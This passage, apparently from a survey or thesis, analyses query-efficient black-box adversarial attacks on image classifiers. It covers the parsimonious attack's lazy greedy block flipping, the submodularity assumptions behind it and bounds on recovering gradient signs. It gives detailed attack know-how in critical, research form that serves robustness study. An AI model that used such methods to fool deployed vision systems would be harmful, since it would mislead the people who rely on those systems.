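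A randomised method called double greedy improves the guarantee from one third to one half. Bian, Buhmann and Krause (2020), in *Continuous Submodular Function Maximization*, credit it to Buchbinder and colleagues (2012). Double greedy starts with an empty set and a full set, then goes through the elements once, either adding each one to the first set or removing it from the second, so that the two sets are equal at the end. *A Unified Approach to Submodular Maximization Under Noise* (2025) gets almost the same guarantee when the function values are noisy. All of these results require submodularity.

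### A counterexample with two pixels

Moon and colleagues show that F need not be submodular. Their classifier has two labels and two pixels x₁ and x₂, both originally 0, with ε = 1 and weights w = (−1, −1). The loss for the true label is

$$f(x)=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-w^{\top}x}}=\log\big(1+e^{x_1+x_2}\big),$$

so raising either pixel makes the true label less probable. The four vertices have these losses:

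| S | x₁ | x₂ | F(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | −1 | −1 | 0.13 |
| {1} | 1 | −1 | 0.69 |
| {2} | −1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 | 2.13 |

Adding pixel 2 raises F by 0.57 when the set is empty and by 1.43 when the set already contains pixel 1. The gain is larger for the larger set, so F is not submodular.

This happens because the loss is a convex function of a weighted sum, f(x) = h(w·x). If all the weights are positive, each pixel value that joins S raises the sum. The slope of h increases as the sum grows, so the next addition raises the loss by more. If all the weights are negative, each addition lowers the sum, and the gains grow by the same argument in reverse. Two pixel values whose weights have opposite signs do have shrinking gains, but any three nonzero weights include two with the same sign, so three are enough to rule out submodularity if h is strictly convex.

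*Provable Non-Convex Optimization and Algorithm Validation via Submodularity* (2019) notes that a concave function of a sum with non-negative weights is submodular. In the two-pixel example, an attacker who targets the other label maximises −log(1 + e^(−x₁−x₂)), which has this form. This objective ranks the four vertices in the same order as before, because with two labels, lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other. But the gains swap. Adding pixel 2 now raises the objective by 1.43 from the empty set and by 0.57 after pixel 1, so the objective is submodular.

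Greedy insertion and local search would make the same choices under both objectives, since in this example their choices depend only on which available image scores highest. However, the theorems apply to only one of the objectives. Submodularity here depends on the scale the attacker uses to measure success, and is weak evidence of how hard the search is.

### Two kinds of curvature

For a smooth function, the same 2019 work gives a test based on second derivatives. A function on the box is submodular if and only if

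$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\le 0\quad\text{for all } i\ne j .$$

*Submodular Functions* (2015) shows that a submodular function remains submodular when each variable is restricted to some of its values, such as the two ends of its interval. A function that is submodular on the whole L-infinity ball is therefore also submodular on its vertices. Submodularity on the vertices alone is a weaker condition. It is enough that, for each pair of variables, the mixed derivative averages to zero or less over the square in which the two vary, for every way of fixing the other variables at the ends of their intervals.

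The argument for searching only vertices uses different second derivatives, those with respect to a single pixel value. If none of them is negative, some vertex is as good as any image in the box. A function can meet this condition and also be submodular. For example, the maximum-cut function, a sum of terms |δᵢ − δⱼ|, is convex and also submodular at the vertices. Maximizing it still requires a search because the best side of the cut for each point depends on where its neighbours are.

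A classifier's loss is unlikely to have this form. If the logits are affine, each label's logit puts one weight on pixel value i and another on pixel value j. The mixed second derivative of the cross-entropy loss in i and j is the covariance of these two weights over labels drawn with the model's predicted probabilities. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries, so their weights probably vary together from label to label. The covariance would then be positive, and the gains would grow.

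Two parts of Moon and colleagues' argument are therefore in tension. They justify vertices with a linear program, but under a linear loss each pixel value has its own best sign, so set optimisation is unnecessary. A search becomes necessary when the loss curves enough that the best sign for one pixel value depends on the signs of others. Such a loss may also be concave in individual pixel values, which weakens the case for vertices, or have positive mixed derivatives, which break submodularity.

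Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for some neural networks, but only under strong assumptions. One result applies to a convolutional text classifier without its softmax layer, with non-overlapping windows and non-negative output weights, and only to word replacements that raise the response of every filter. Another applies to a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, positive weights and a concave activation. Their set function also differs from F. It gives the best result achievable by replacing any subset of the words in S, so adding words to S can never make the result worse, whereas Moon and colleagues' attacker must raise every pixel value in S.

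### What a local optimum guarantees

Moon and colleagues accept that F is not submodular and ask how well local search does if the violation is small. Local search adds elements as long as this raises F, then removes elements as long as this raises F, and repeats both steps until no single change helps. The final set S is a local optimum in which no single sign flip in the image improves the result, so F(S) ≥ F(S ∪ {a}) for every a outside S, and F(S) ≥ F(S∖{a}) for every a inside it.

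A local optimum can be worse than the best vertex. In another two-pixel example, the true label has logit 0 and two rivals have logits 2(x₁ + x₂) and −1.5(x₁ + x₂). With both pixels down, the loss is 3.05, because the second rival is very probable. Raising one pixel makes the sum zero and drops the loss to 1.10, but raising both gives 4.02. A search that starts at the empty set, with both pixels down, therefore stays there. Moon and colleagues' method returns the better of S and its complement V∖S, which finds the best vertex in this case. In a larger image, taking the complement also reverses every other sign, so it may not fix one bad pair.

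The comparison with the complement comes from the proof of the one-third guarantee, which is short when F is submodular. An element that isn't worth adding to S isn't worth adding to a larger set either, so S is at least as good as every set that contains it. The mirror-image argument shows that S is at least as good as its own subsets. This gives two inequalities with the best set C:

$$F(S)\ge F(S\cap C),\qquad F(S)\ge F(S\cup C).$$

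Submodularity is equivalent to F(A) + F(B) ≥ F(A ∪ B) + F(A ∩ B) for all sets A and B. Applying this twice gives

$$F(S\cup C)+F(V\setminus S)\ge F(V)+F(C\setminus S),$$
$$F(S\cap C)+F(C\setminus S)\ge F(C)+F(\emptyset).$$

Adding all four inequalities and cancelling leaves

$$2F(S)+F(V\setminus S)\ge F(C)+F(\emptyset)+F(V).$$

If F is never negative, we can drop the last two terms, so the larger of F(S) and F(V∖S) is at least F(C)/3.

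For an untargeted attack, one third of the best loss may be enough. If the best loss is 10, the attack is guaranteed a loss of at least 3.3, so the true label's probability is at most 3.6% and another label very likely has a higher one.

For a targeted attack, F is the negative of a loss, so it is never positive. Moon and colleagues note that one can add a constant to make it non-negative, which they call a standard trick. The constant doesn't affect the search, but it weakens the guarantee. The last inequality shows by how much, because it holds whatever the sign of F. By that inequality, the better of S and V∖S does at least as well as the average of the best vertex, the all-lowered image and the all-raised image. If the target's loss is 0.1 at the best vertex and 10 at the other two, the guarantee is only that the loss is at most 6.7, which corresponds to a target probability of about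 0.1%.

Reaching a local optimum can also take a long time. Feige and colleagues explain that finding an exact one is hard even for maximum cut, so their algorithm ignores very small improvements. Even then, their bound on the number of queries grows as n³ log n, and n³ is about seven million for 192 elements. Moon and colleagues' attack makes one round of insertions and one of deletions before it moves to smaller blocks of pixels, so it may not reach the local optimum that the theorem assumes.

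### The submodularity index

To extend the guarantee to functions that are only roughly submodular, Moon and colleagues use the submodularity index of Zhou and Spanos (2016), in *Causal meets Submodular*. The index compares the gains from adding elements separately with the gain from adding them together. For pairs, it is

$$\lambda_F(V,2)=\min_{A,\;i,j\notin A}\big[\Delta(i\mid A)+\Delta(j\mid A)-\big(F(A\cup\{i,j\})-F(A)\big)\big].$$

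A submodular function has an index of zero or more. In the two-pixel example, each pixel alone gains 0.57 and both together gain 2.00, so the index is about −0.87.

Moon and colleagues prove that a local optimum S of a non-negative F satisfies

$$2F(S)+F(V\setminus S)\ge F(C)+\lambda_F(V,2)\,\xi .$$

Here ξ is a count of pairs of elements:

$$\xi=\binom{|S\setminus C|}{2}+\binom{|C\setminus S|}{2}+|V\setminus(S\cup C)|\,|S|+|C\setminus S|\,|S\cap C| .$$

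If the right-hand side is not negative, the better of S and V∖S has a value of at least a third of it. The proof replaces every use of submodularity with the worst violation found anywhere, and the multiplier ξ comes from counting these replacements.

That count is large. On ImageNet, the attack starts with 8 × 8 blocks in each of three colour channels, or 192 elements. Suppose S and C each contain 96 blocks and share 48, as two random halves would on average. The four terms of ξ are then 1,128, 1,128, 4,608 and 2,304, for a total of 9,168. If the best loss is 10, an index of −0.0011 is enough to bring the right-hand side to zero. The index in the two-pixel example is also negative, and its magnitude is almost 800 times larger. With single pixel values as elements at Inception v3's resolution, the same proportions give a ξ of about 18 billion.

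However, the theorem is too pessimistic to be evidence against local search. If S and C are the same set of 96 blocks, ξ is 9,216, slightly higher than before, so the correction can make the guarantee useless even when the search has found the best vertex.

The index is also hard to check for a real classifier, because it is a minimum over all pairs in all contexts, and one unusual pair in one unusual image can determine it. Zhou and Spanos say that computing it directly is hard and derive lower bounds for their own sensor and predictor selection problems. *Approximate Submodularity and Its Implications in Discrete Optimization* (2019) points out that they give no general bounds. A researcher could sample pairs at four queries each, but the lowest sampled value is only an upper bound on the index, so sampling could show that the guarantee is empty but not that it is useful.

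Guarantees based on other measures of approximate submodularity also have strict conditions. *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (2024) uses a different measure of deviation and studies greedy insertion of at most k elements. Greedy insertion is guaranteed to reach a constant fraction of the maximum if the deviation is at most 1/k, which is about 1% for k = 96. With somewhat larger deviations, it can lose any such guarantee, even on functions that are close to a plain sum. These are worst-case results, and greedy insertion may do much better on a trained classifier.

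### Local search, greedy insertion and PGD compared

The practical evidence for set search comes from the CIFAR-10 experiment in which local search reached slightly higher losses than white-box PGD. On the same 100 images, Moon and colleagues found that greedy insertion generally reached a loss comparable to PGD's.

This is a strong result for methods that use no gradients and can submit only vertices, but it concerns the loss they reach and doesn't account for the number of queries they need. If each of the 3,072 pixel values were a separate element and half of them ended up in S, plain greedy insertion would need about 3.5 million queries per image. The comparison also covers only one network, which its developers had trained to resist attacks, so it doesn't establish that set search would match PGD on an undefended ImageNet model.

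Of the two results, greedy insertion's is more informative about the shape of F. Greedy insertion never removes an element, so a pixel value that looked good early but turned bad later stays in the set. If this happened often and mattered much, greedy insertion should have fallen well behind local search. Its losses suggest instead that, for most pixel values that matter, the best sign changes little as the other signs change.

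Stable signs would explain the success of both methods better than submodularity does. Suppose the marginal gain of each pixel value is always positive or always negative, whatever the context, though its size may vary. Greedy insertion then adds exactly the values with positive gains and reaches the best vertex. The two-pixel counterexample meets this condition. Pixel 2 gains 0.57 or 1.43, and greedy insertion raises it either way. Local search does slightly better than greedy insertion on CIFAR-10, so the condition does not hold exactly there. If it did, no deletion could have raised the loss.

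## The parsimonious attack: local search with lazy block flipping

Greedy insertion over single pixel values needs far too many queries. Moon and colleagues reduce the number to a few hundred for a typical untargeted attack by flipping large blocks of pixel values before small ones and by not remeasuring every marginal gain after each flip.

### A greedy pixel search from 2016

Greedy search had already worked as a black-box attack under a different limit. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) changed a few pixels by a large amount instead of changing all of them by at most ε. The attack draws 10% of the pixel positions at random, perturbs each one separately, and measures the probability of the true label. It then changes the five pixels that lower this probability most. It looks for the next five in small squares around those,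 and continues for up to 150 rounds.

On ImageNet, the attack changed about 0.5% of the pixels on average and raised the error rate of one VGG network from 58% to 94%. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report running times rather than query counts, but we can estimate the counts from their settings. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 positions, so the first round takes about 5,000 queries, and each later round takes up to 500.

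This procedure doesn't carry over well to the L-infinity ball, where an attacker benefits from changing every pixel value. At five pixels a round, covering an image at Inception v3's resolution would take almost 18,000 rounds. The 2016 attack also tests each pixel with one perturbation but applies a different one, and it changes all five pixels without first checking their combined effect. Moon and colleagues' attack tests the exact change it may then make.

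### The steps in order

The attacker works with a set S of blocks that receive plus ε, and all other blocks receive minus ε. Each block is a square of pixel values in one colour channel. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start with S empty, so that every pixel value is ε lower than in the original, and divide the image into large blocks.
2. Add blocks to S by lazy greedy insertion for as long as this raises the objective F.
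3. Remove blocks from S by lazy greedy deletion for as long as this raises F.
4. Compare S with its complement and keep the better of the two.
5. Split every block into four smaller ones and go back to step 2.

The attack ends when the model gives a wrong label (or the target label), when the queries run out, or when F stops rising.

Large blocks help only if many of the pixel values in a block should move the same way. Under the linear approximation with gradient g, flipping block b from minus to plus changes the objective by 2ε times the sum of the gradient entries in the block. With the best sign for each block, the objective rises above its value at the original image by

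$$\epsilon\sum_b\Big|\sum_{i\in b} g_i\Big| ,$$

whereas a free choice of sign for every pixel value gives ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|. Entries with opposite signs cancel inside a block.

On ImageNet, the largest blocks each cover about 1,400 pixel values. If all gradient entries had the same size and 60% of those in each block shared a sign, the blocks would achieve 20% of the full rise. With random signs, they would achieve about 2%. The coarse search can therefore achieve much more of the rise when neighbouring gradient entries are similar, a property Bandits also relies on.

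### Lazy insertion with five blocks

Plain greedy insertion measures the gain of every remaining block, adds the best one, and measures all the others again. Lazy greedy, which Moon and colleagues take from Minoux (1978), skips most of the repeat measurements. If F is submodular, a block's gain can only shrink as S grows, so an old measurement is an upper bound on the current gain. So when a block's new gain exceeds the old gains of all the others, that block must be the best, and the attacker can add it without measuring the rest again.

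The attacker stores the old gains in a max-heap, a data structure that gives quick access to its largest entry. Using the heap costs no queries. At each step he takes the top block, measures its gain again, and compares the result with the next entry in the heap. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the new gain is larger than the next entry and positive, he adds the block to S.
- If it is larger than the next entry but not positive, he stops.
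- If it is smaller than the next entry, he puts the block back with its new gain.

Suppose there are five blocks, A to E, and F is submodular. One possible run is:

| Query | Block measured | S at the time | Gain | Next entry in the heap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | A, B, C, D, E | Empty | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, −0.3 | 0.7 (B) | Add A |
| 6 | B | {A} | 0.5 | 0.4 (C) | Add B |
| 7 | C | {A, B} | 0.1 | 0.2 (D) | Put C back at 0.1 |
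| 8 | D | {A, B} | 0.15 | 0.1 (C) | Add D |
| 9 | C | {A, B, D} | −0.05 | −0.3 (E) | Stop |

Plain greedy insertion ends with the same set, but it measures five blocks, then four, then three, then two, for a total of 14 queries. Lazy greedy uses nine. (The published pseudocode also measures A a second time before adding it, which makes ten, but A's gain cannot have changed in between.)

Lazy greedy saves more queries as the number of blocks grows. With 64 blocks, half of which end up in S, plain greedy insertion needs 1,584 queries. Lazy greedy needs 97 if no block goes back into the heap: 64 for the first pass, one for each block added, and one to stop. In the worst case, it needs as many queries as plain greedy insertion. Moon and colleagues cite speedups of several orders of magnitude, but those come from other problems, such as detecting outbreaks in networks. They mention a variant,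 Stochastic-Greedy, for attackers who need a strict limit on the number of queries.

The first pass resembles the gradient estimation that the attack is meant to avoid. Dividing a block's gain by 2ε gives a finite-difference estimate of the sum of the gradient entries in that block. ZOO measures slopes for single pixel values in a similar way, with a tiny probe. Here the probe is the full flip, and the effect of changing about 1,400 values at once is much easier to distinguish from rounding error. The attacker also doesn't have to choose a probe size or a step size, because the image tested is the one he would move to.

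### When an old gain is not an upper bound

The shortcut depends on submodularity, which the attack's objective does not satisfy in general. Without submodularity, a block's gain can grow as other blocks are flipped. A block far down in the heap may then have become the best one, and the attack would miss it because it measures only the block at the top.

Lazy greedy can miss a block whose gain rises during the run. Suppose the example is unchanged except that adding A to S raises E's gain from −0.3 to 0.6. E is then the best block to add next, ahead of B at 0.5, but the heap still lists it at −0.3. Lazy greedy therefore proceeds as in the table, stops after the ninth query without measuring E again, and finishes with a total gain of 1.55. Plain greedy insertion finds E and reaches 2.15.

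The attacker stops only when every entry left in the heap is negative, so stopping early cannot miss a block whose last measured gain was positive. If each block's gain keeps its sign, lazy greedy therefore ends with the same set as plain greedy, though it may add blocks in a different order, which can delay success.

Growing gains can even save queries. If the gain of the block at the top of the heap has grown, that block is certain to beat the next entry, so the attacker adds it after measuring it just once more. Blocks go back into the heap only when their gains have shrunk. The harmful case is a block whose gain changes from negative to positive because other blocks have joined S.

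Moon and colleagues do not report how often this happens. The attacker could count some cases without extra queries, because the attack already has an old and a new gain for every block it measures again, and F has violated submodularity whenever the new gain is larger. This count would miss blocks like E, which the attacker never measures again. Finding those would take additional queries on the blocks left in the heap.

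### Deletion and the complement

Deletion works the same way. The attacker measures how much F would change if he removed each block from S, puts these changes in a heap, and removes the block with the largest gain for as long as this raises F. In the original five-block example, removing A, B or D would lower F by 0.65, 0.5 or 0.15 respectively, so all three stay.

With the largest blocks, deletion reverses insertions that later ones have made unhelpful. It matters more once the blocks have split, because a small block starts in S if the large block containing it went up, and only deletion can lower it. Insertion then tests the blocks that are down, and deletion tests those that are up.

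The one-third guarantee requires comparing S with its complement. This comparison takes one query and should rarely change the result. If the objective were linear and S raised it above its value at the original image, the complement would lower it below that value by the same amount.

Moon and colleagues do only one round of insertion and deletion per level to save queries. A second round of insertion would have measured block E again, giving the attacker a chance to correct lazy greedy's mistakes. He instead gets that chance when he tests the four quarters of E separately.

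### Splitting the blocks

When a block splits, its four parts inherit its sign. The image doesn't change, so splitting requires no queries and preserves the gains in F from the coarse search. The attacker can then flip the parts of each block where the opposite sign gives a higher F. F never falls during the attack because the attacker accepts only changes that raise it, whereas a step along an estimated gradient, as in NES or Bandits, can lower it.

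On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, the first blocks are 4 pixels wide. On ImageNet they are 32 wide, but Inception v3 takes 299 by 299 images, and 299 is not divisible by 32. Moon and colleagues therefore choose the signs on a 256 by 256 grid and enlarge the result to the image size, so a block 32 cells wide becomes about 37 pixels wide.

The attack enlarges the grid by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies values, so every pixel value still moves by exactly ε and the image remains a vertex. Interpolation that averages neighbouring cells would produce intermediate values along the edges between blocks. The attack cannot reach every vertex, because the grid holds only 196,608 signs for 268,203 pixel values. Some neighbouring pixels therefore always share a sign, however small the blocks become.

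### Mini-batches

Lazy greedy has to measure every block outside S before its first flip. On ImageNet that takes 192 queries, and with smaller blocks it could take thousands. To avoid this, Moon and colleagues divide the blocks into mini-batches of 64. They run insertion and deletion on one mini-batch, then move on to the next and keep the changes already made, so the first flip comes after about 64 queries.

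Splitting the blocks into mini-batches makes the search greedy only within each mini-batch. The best block in the image may be in the last mini-batch, in which case the attacker reaches it only after working through all the others. If each block's gain keeps its sign as other blocks are flipped, this affects only the order of the flips, but the order matters when an attack stops at the first wrong label.

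Moon and colleagues do not state how they divide the blocks into mini-batches or in what order they take them. This could matter because a mini-batch has 64 blocks, the same number as one colour channel at the start of the attack. If the mini-batches followed the channels, the attack would settle all the signs for one colour before trying the next, while a random division would mix the colours from the beginning.

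### Counting queries level by level

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 attacks both start with a grid of 8 by 8 blocks in each of three colour channels, or 192 blocks in total, and every split multiplies that number by four. Each block costs at least one query per level, since insertion measures all the blocks outside S and deletion measures all those inside it. This gives a lower bound on the number of queries needed to finish each level:

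| Level | Block side, ImageNet grid | Block side, CIFAR-10 | Blocks | Minimum queries to finish this level and all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 4 | 192 | 192 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 768 | 960 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 3,072 | 4,032 |
| 4 | 4 | – | 12,288 | 16,320 |
| 5 | 2 | – | 49,152 | 65,472 |
| 6 | 1 | – | 196,608 | 262,080 |

Moon and colleagues' query limits therefore restrict how fine the pattern can become. Untargeted attacks on ImageNet may use 10,000 queries, which is too few to finish level 4. Targeted attacks may use 100,000, which is too few to finish level 6. Only the CIFAR-10 limit of 20,000 queries allows an attack to work through every pixel value.

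The attack uses more queries than the minimum because it repeats some measurements. Suppose half the blocks in each mini-batch go up at level 1, no block goes back into the heap, and deletion removes nothing. Insertion then takes 97 queries per mini-batch, and deletion takes 33, one for each block in S and one to stop. The total for the three mini-batches is 390 queries.

The median untargeted attack on ImageNet with ε at 0.05 took 237 queries. On these assumptions, it ended near the end of the second mini-batch, with all the blocks in the third still lowered. It could have finished level 1 within 237 queries only if it had raised no more than about 20 of the 192 blocks. So about half of the successful attacks probably never split a block. Those attacks changed the image in coloured squares about 37 pixels wide, and fewer than 192 signs fully describe the changes.

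Harder attacks go further:

| Attack | Median queries | Latest level the median attack could have reached |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted, ε = 0.05 | 237 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted, ε = 8/255 | 356 | 2 |
| ImageNet, untargeted, ε = 0.03 | 420 | 2 |
| ImageNet, untargeted, ε = 0.01 | 1,249 | 3 |
| ImageNet, targeted, ε = 0.05 | 5,373 | 4 |

The last column uses the minimum counts, so the true level may be lower. With a smaller box, each flip changes the loss less, and the attacker needs more of the fine detail that large blocks cancel out. Large blocks are evidently rarely enough for targeted attacks.

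Moon and colleagues write that most attacks end in the early stages and rarely reach the finest blocks. The medians support this for successful attacks, but not for CIFAR-10 as a whole, where 52% of attacks failed. A failed attack must work through all three levels, down to single pixel values, which takes at least 4,032 queries. The query figures for CIFAR-10 describe only the successful attacks, because including the failures would put the average above 2,000 instead of the reported 1,261.

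With mini-batches and half the blocks going up, plain greedy insertion would take 4,752 queries at level 1, while the lazy version would take 291. A single pass that flips each block in turn and keeps the flips that raise F would take only 192. If every gain keeps its sign, this pass finds the same set as greedy insertion. Lazy greedy uses its extra queries to make the most valuable flips in each mini-batch first and to check each flip again before making it. Moon and colleagues do not compare their attack with such a single pass, so we can't tell from their results whether the extra queries are worthwhile.

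### How many settings the attack has

Moon and colleagues describe the initial block size as their method's only hyperparameter. To test how much it matters, they ran untargeted attacks on ImageNet with initial block sizes of 32, 64 and 128. They also ran Bandits with three values each for the exploration setting, the finite-difference probe and the tile size, keeping its other two settings fixed. The success rate of their own attack stayed high and varied little, while both the success rate and the average number of queries varied more for Bandits. In a supplementary plot, their attack was also less sensitive to hyperparameter choice at every query limit.

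The comparison is uneven, however. The exploration setting and the probe for Bandits each varied over a hundredfold range, but the block size varied only fourfold, and no block size tested was smaller than the standard one. An attack that starts with blocks of 128 has 12 blocks, then 48, and then the same 192 as the standard version. The extra levels add at least 60 queries, and the attack then continues much as it would have from the standard start. Starting with blocks of 16 or 8 would have been a more demanding test and would have shown how much the attack depends on its coarsest level.

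The method also has more than one setting: the mini-batch size, the single round of insertion and deletion, the 256 by 256 grid, the separate blocks for each colour channel, and the all-lowered starting image. Moon and colleagues fix these and report no tests of other values. The commands in *parsimonious blackbox attack* (Moon, An and Song, 2019), the repository that accompanies their work, set only ε, the query limit and whether the attack is targeted, so a user of the code would hardly notice the other settings.

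Still, these choices differ in kind from the settings of NES and Bandits, where a learning rate or probe size has to suit the scale of the loss and the size of the box. Moon and colleagues' settings are numbers of blocks and rounds, which don't have to match either. They used mini-batches of 64 in every experiment and first blocks of 32 for all the main ImageNet results, across three values of ε and both kinds of attack. Even the change to blocks of 4 on CIFAR-10 keeps the same 8 by 8 starting grid. The attack's success across all these cases is better evidence that it needs little tuning than the sweep over three block sizes is.

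## The gradient's signs as a hidden binary code

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly use the gradient, which Moon and colleagues had not used, to choose a vertex of the L-infinity ball. As in FGSM, they take the signs of the gradient at the original image as the coordinates of a good vertex. They ask how many queries an attacker needs to learn those signs while ignoring the sizes of the entries. For an image at Inception v3's resolution, the attacker has to learn a binary code of 268,203 signs, each plus or minus one.

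*signSGD via Zeroth-Order Oracle* had already described ZO-signSGD, which, like NES, estimates a gradient from loss values and then keeps only the signs. According to the paper's analysis, working from loss values needs √n times as many iterations as using the true gradient's signs, or about 518 times as many at Inception v3's resolution. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly instead wanted to search for the signs directly.

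### Two ways to state the problem

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the original image, and let q* be its sign vector. If an entry of g is zero, either sign will do. The Hamming distance between a guess q and q* is the number of positions in which they differ. The gradient sign estimation problem is to find the q with the smallest Hamming distance to q*, using a limited number of loss queries.

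The attacker cannot measure this distance, but he can estimate the directional derivative along q from two loss values. Since every entry of q is plus or minus one,

$$q^{\top}g=\sum_{i\ \text{right}}|g_i|-\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}|g_i|=\sum_i|g_i|-2\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}|g_i| .$$

Each correct sign adds the magnitude of its gradient entry to the directional derivative, and each wrong sign subtracts it. The derivative is largest when every sign is correct, which is also when the Hamming distance is zero. Minimising the distance over sign vectors therefore has the same solution as maximising the derivative, and this solution gives the vertex that FGSM would choose.

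Ilyas and colleagues defined the attacker's task as finding a unit vector whose expected inner product with the gradient is largest. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly keep the inner product but allow only sign vectors, which turns a continuous problem into a choice among 2ⁿ binary codes for an n-dimensional input.

The two objectives agree on the best code but can disagree about all the others. Suppose the gradient has four entries of sizes 5, 1, 1 and 1:

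| Wrong signs | Hamming distance | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 |
| The entry of size 5 | 1 | −2 |
| All three entries of size 1 | 3 | 2 |

The code with three wrong signs raises the loss, while the code with one wrong sign lowers it. An attacker who has to stop before finding q* should therefore prefer a high directional derivative to a small Hamming distance.

### How many signs have to be right

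Ilyas and colleagues had already tested how many wrong signs an attack can tolerate. They ran FGSM on 1,000 random ImageNet images with ε at 0.05, using the true sign for some of the pixel values and a random sign for the rest. When they used true signs for a random 20% of the values, the network misclassified more than 60% of the images. This rate may overstate the attack's success, because they describe it as a share of all 1,000 images, including any that the network misclassified before the attack.

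Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated this "noisy FGSM" on ImageNet and extended it to MNIST and CIFAR-10. Out of 1,000 images per dataset, they counted only those the network had classified correctly, which were 987 for MNIST, 962 for CIFAR-10 and 792 for ImageNet. They limited the change to each value to 0.3 for MNIST, 12 on a scale from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10, and 0.05 for ImageNet. On all three datasets, using the true signs for the 30% of values with the largest gradient entries was enough to make the networks misclassify about 70% of the images.

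Half of the random signs in these experiments are right by chance, so the total share of right signs is not 20% or 30% but about 60% in the ImageNet result of Ilyas and colleagues and 65% in the results for the largest entries. The size of the loss increase matters more than this share. Under the linear approximation, the effects of the random signs cancel on average, so keeping a random 20% of the true signs gives 20% of the full FGSM increase. Keeping the signs of the largest 30% of entries gives more than 30% of the increase, and would give about 58% if the gradient entries followed a bell curve centered on zero.

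An attacker can therefore tolerate many wrong signs on small entries, but still needs better estimates than NES provides in one step. If the entries are normally distributed, the earlier estimate of 0.01 for the cosine between an NES estimate and the true gradient corresponds to about 50.3% correct signs.

The tolerance also depends on the size of the box. When Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly limited the Euclidean length of the change instead, noisy FGSM did significantly worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10, probably because each pixel value then moves much less. A sign vector scaled to their MNIST limit, a length of 3, moves each of the 784 values by only 0.11 instead of 0.3. Recovering every sign only lets the attacker run FGSM, which failed on 32% of the CIFAR-10 images under the Euclidean limit.

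### Bounds for an oracle that returns the distance

Suppose the attacker had a Hamming oracle, which returns the exact Hamming distance between his guess and the hidden code. Vaishampayan (2012), in *Query Matrices for Retrieving Binary Vectors Based on the Hamming Distance Oracle*, proves a lower bound on the number of queries by counting. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to n, so there are n + 1 possible answers, and m queries can produce at most (n + 1)^m different series of answers. Every one of the 2ⁿ codes needs its own series, so

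$$2^n\le (n+1)^m,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m\ge\frac{n}{\log_2(n+1)} .$$

Vaishampayan considers queries that the attacker fixes in advance. The count also holds if the attacker chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, because he would make the same queries for any two codes that produce the same answers.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that n queries are always enough to recover all n signs. The distance r from a guess q to the true code q* satisfies r = (n − q·q*)/2, so every answer gives a linear equation in the unknown signs, and n linearly independent guesses give enough equations to solve for them. One simple method is to query any code, then flip one sign at a time, querying after each flip. The distance falls by one if the flip was right and rises by one if it was wrong. After n − 1 flips, the last sign can be calculated from the first distance and the signs already found.

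This upper bound alone is no improvement over finite differences, which recover the whole gradient, including magnitudes, with n + 1 queries. Any saving has to come from queries that test many signs at once. For example, with five signs, writing 1 for plus and 0 for minus, an attacker can query the codes 00000, 00011, 00101 and 01001. The hidden code's distance from 00000 is its number of ones. Combined with that number, its distances from the other three codes give the number of ones in positions 4 and 5, positions 3 and 5, and positions 2 and 5, respectively.

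If any pair has no ones or two ones, the attacker knows the fifth sign and can work out the others. If every pair has exactly one, either the fifth position is 1 and the second, third and fourth are 0, or the fifth is 0 and those three are 1. The whole code has at most two ones in the first case and at least three in the second, so the attacker can tell them apart from the total number of ones. Four queries therefore identify all 32 codes.

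For longer codes, Vaishampayan constructs 1,275 queries that identify any code of 2,500 signs, and proves that the ratio of queries to signs can come arbitrarily close to zero. *On the Metric Dimension of Cartesian Products of Graphs* gives the exact limit for queries fixed in advance, taken from the related puzzle of finding the light coins in a pile with as few weighings as possible. For large n, about 2n/log₂ n queries are necessary and sufficient, roughly twice the lower bound:

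| Dataset | Signs (n) | No method can use fewer than | Approximate need if fixed in advance | Always enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 82 | 163 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 266 | 530 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet (Inception v3) | 268,203 | 14,873 | 29,700 | 268,203 |

The factor of two arises because the possible answers are not equally likely. A random guess almost always gets about half the positions wrong. At Inception v3's resolution, its distance from the hidden code is typically within a few hundred of 134,000. One bit of information halves the number of remaining candidates, and such an answer carries about 10 bits instead of the 18 that the counting argument allows.

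Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly write that their view "theoretically guarantees" a query complexity of Ω(n/log₂(n + 1)). Ω denotes a lower bound, so no method can use far fewer queries, but the bound doesn't establish that any method can use so few. The coin-weighing result establishes that one can, to within a factor of about two, but only if the attacker has a true Hamming oracle.

### Successful attacks learn only part of the code

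Even the lower bound for ImageNet, about 14,900 queries, exceeds the 10,000 that attackers are often allowed. Yet *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2020) reports that its attack used an average of 12 queries on MNIST, where the lower bound is 82, and 579 on ImageNet.

A loss value can carry more information than a distance, but these attacks still make too few queries to determine an arbitrary code. If each loss is a 32-bit number, 12 queries return at most 384 bits for a 784-bit code, and 579 queries return at most 18,528 bits for a 268,203-bit code. The attacks therefore cannot depend on recovering every sign of an arbitrary code, though regular patterns, such as large areas with the same sign, would make a code easier to learn.

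Learning part of the code takes much less information, and noisy FGSM suggests that getting 60% of the signs right is often enough for an attack to succeed. By a standard result in information theory, getting 60% of n random signs right takes at least about 0.029n bits, compared with n bits for all of them. At Inception v3's resolution that is about 7,800 bits, which would take at least 432 queries to a Hamming oracle. This is again only a lower bound, but it is within the range of query counts at which attacks succeed.

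### Why the loss does not give the distance

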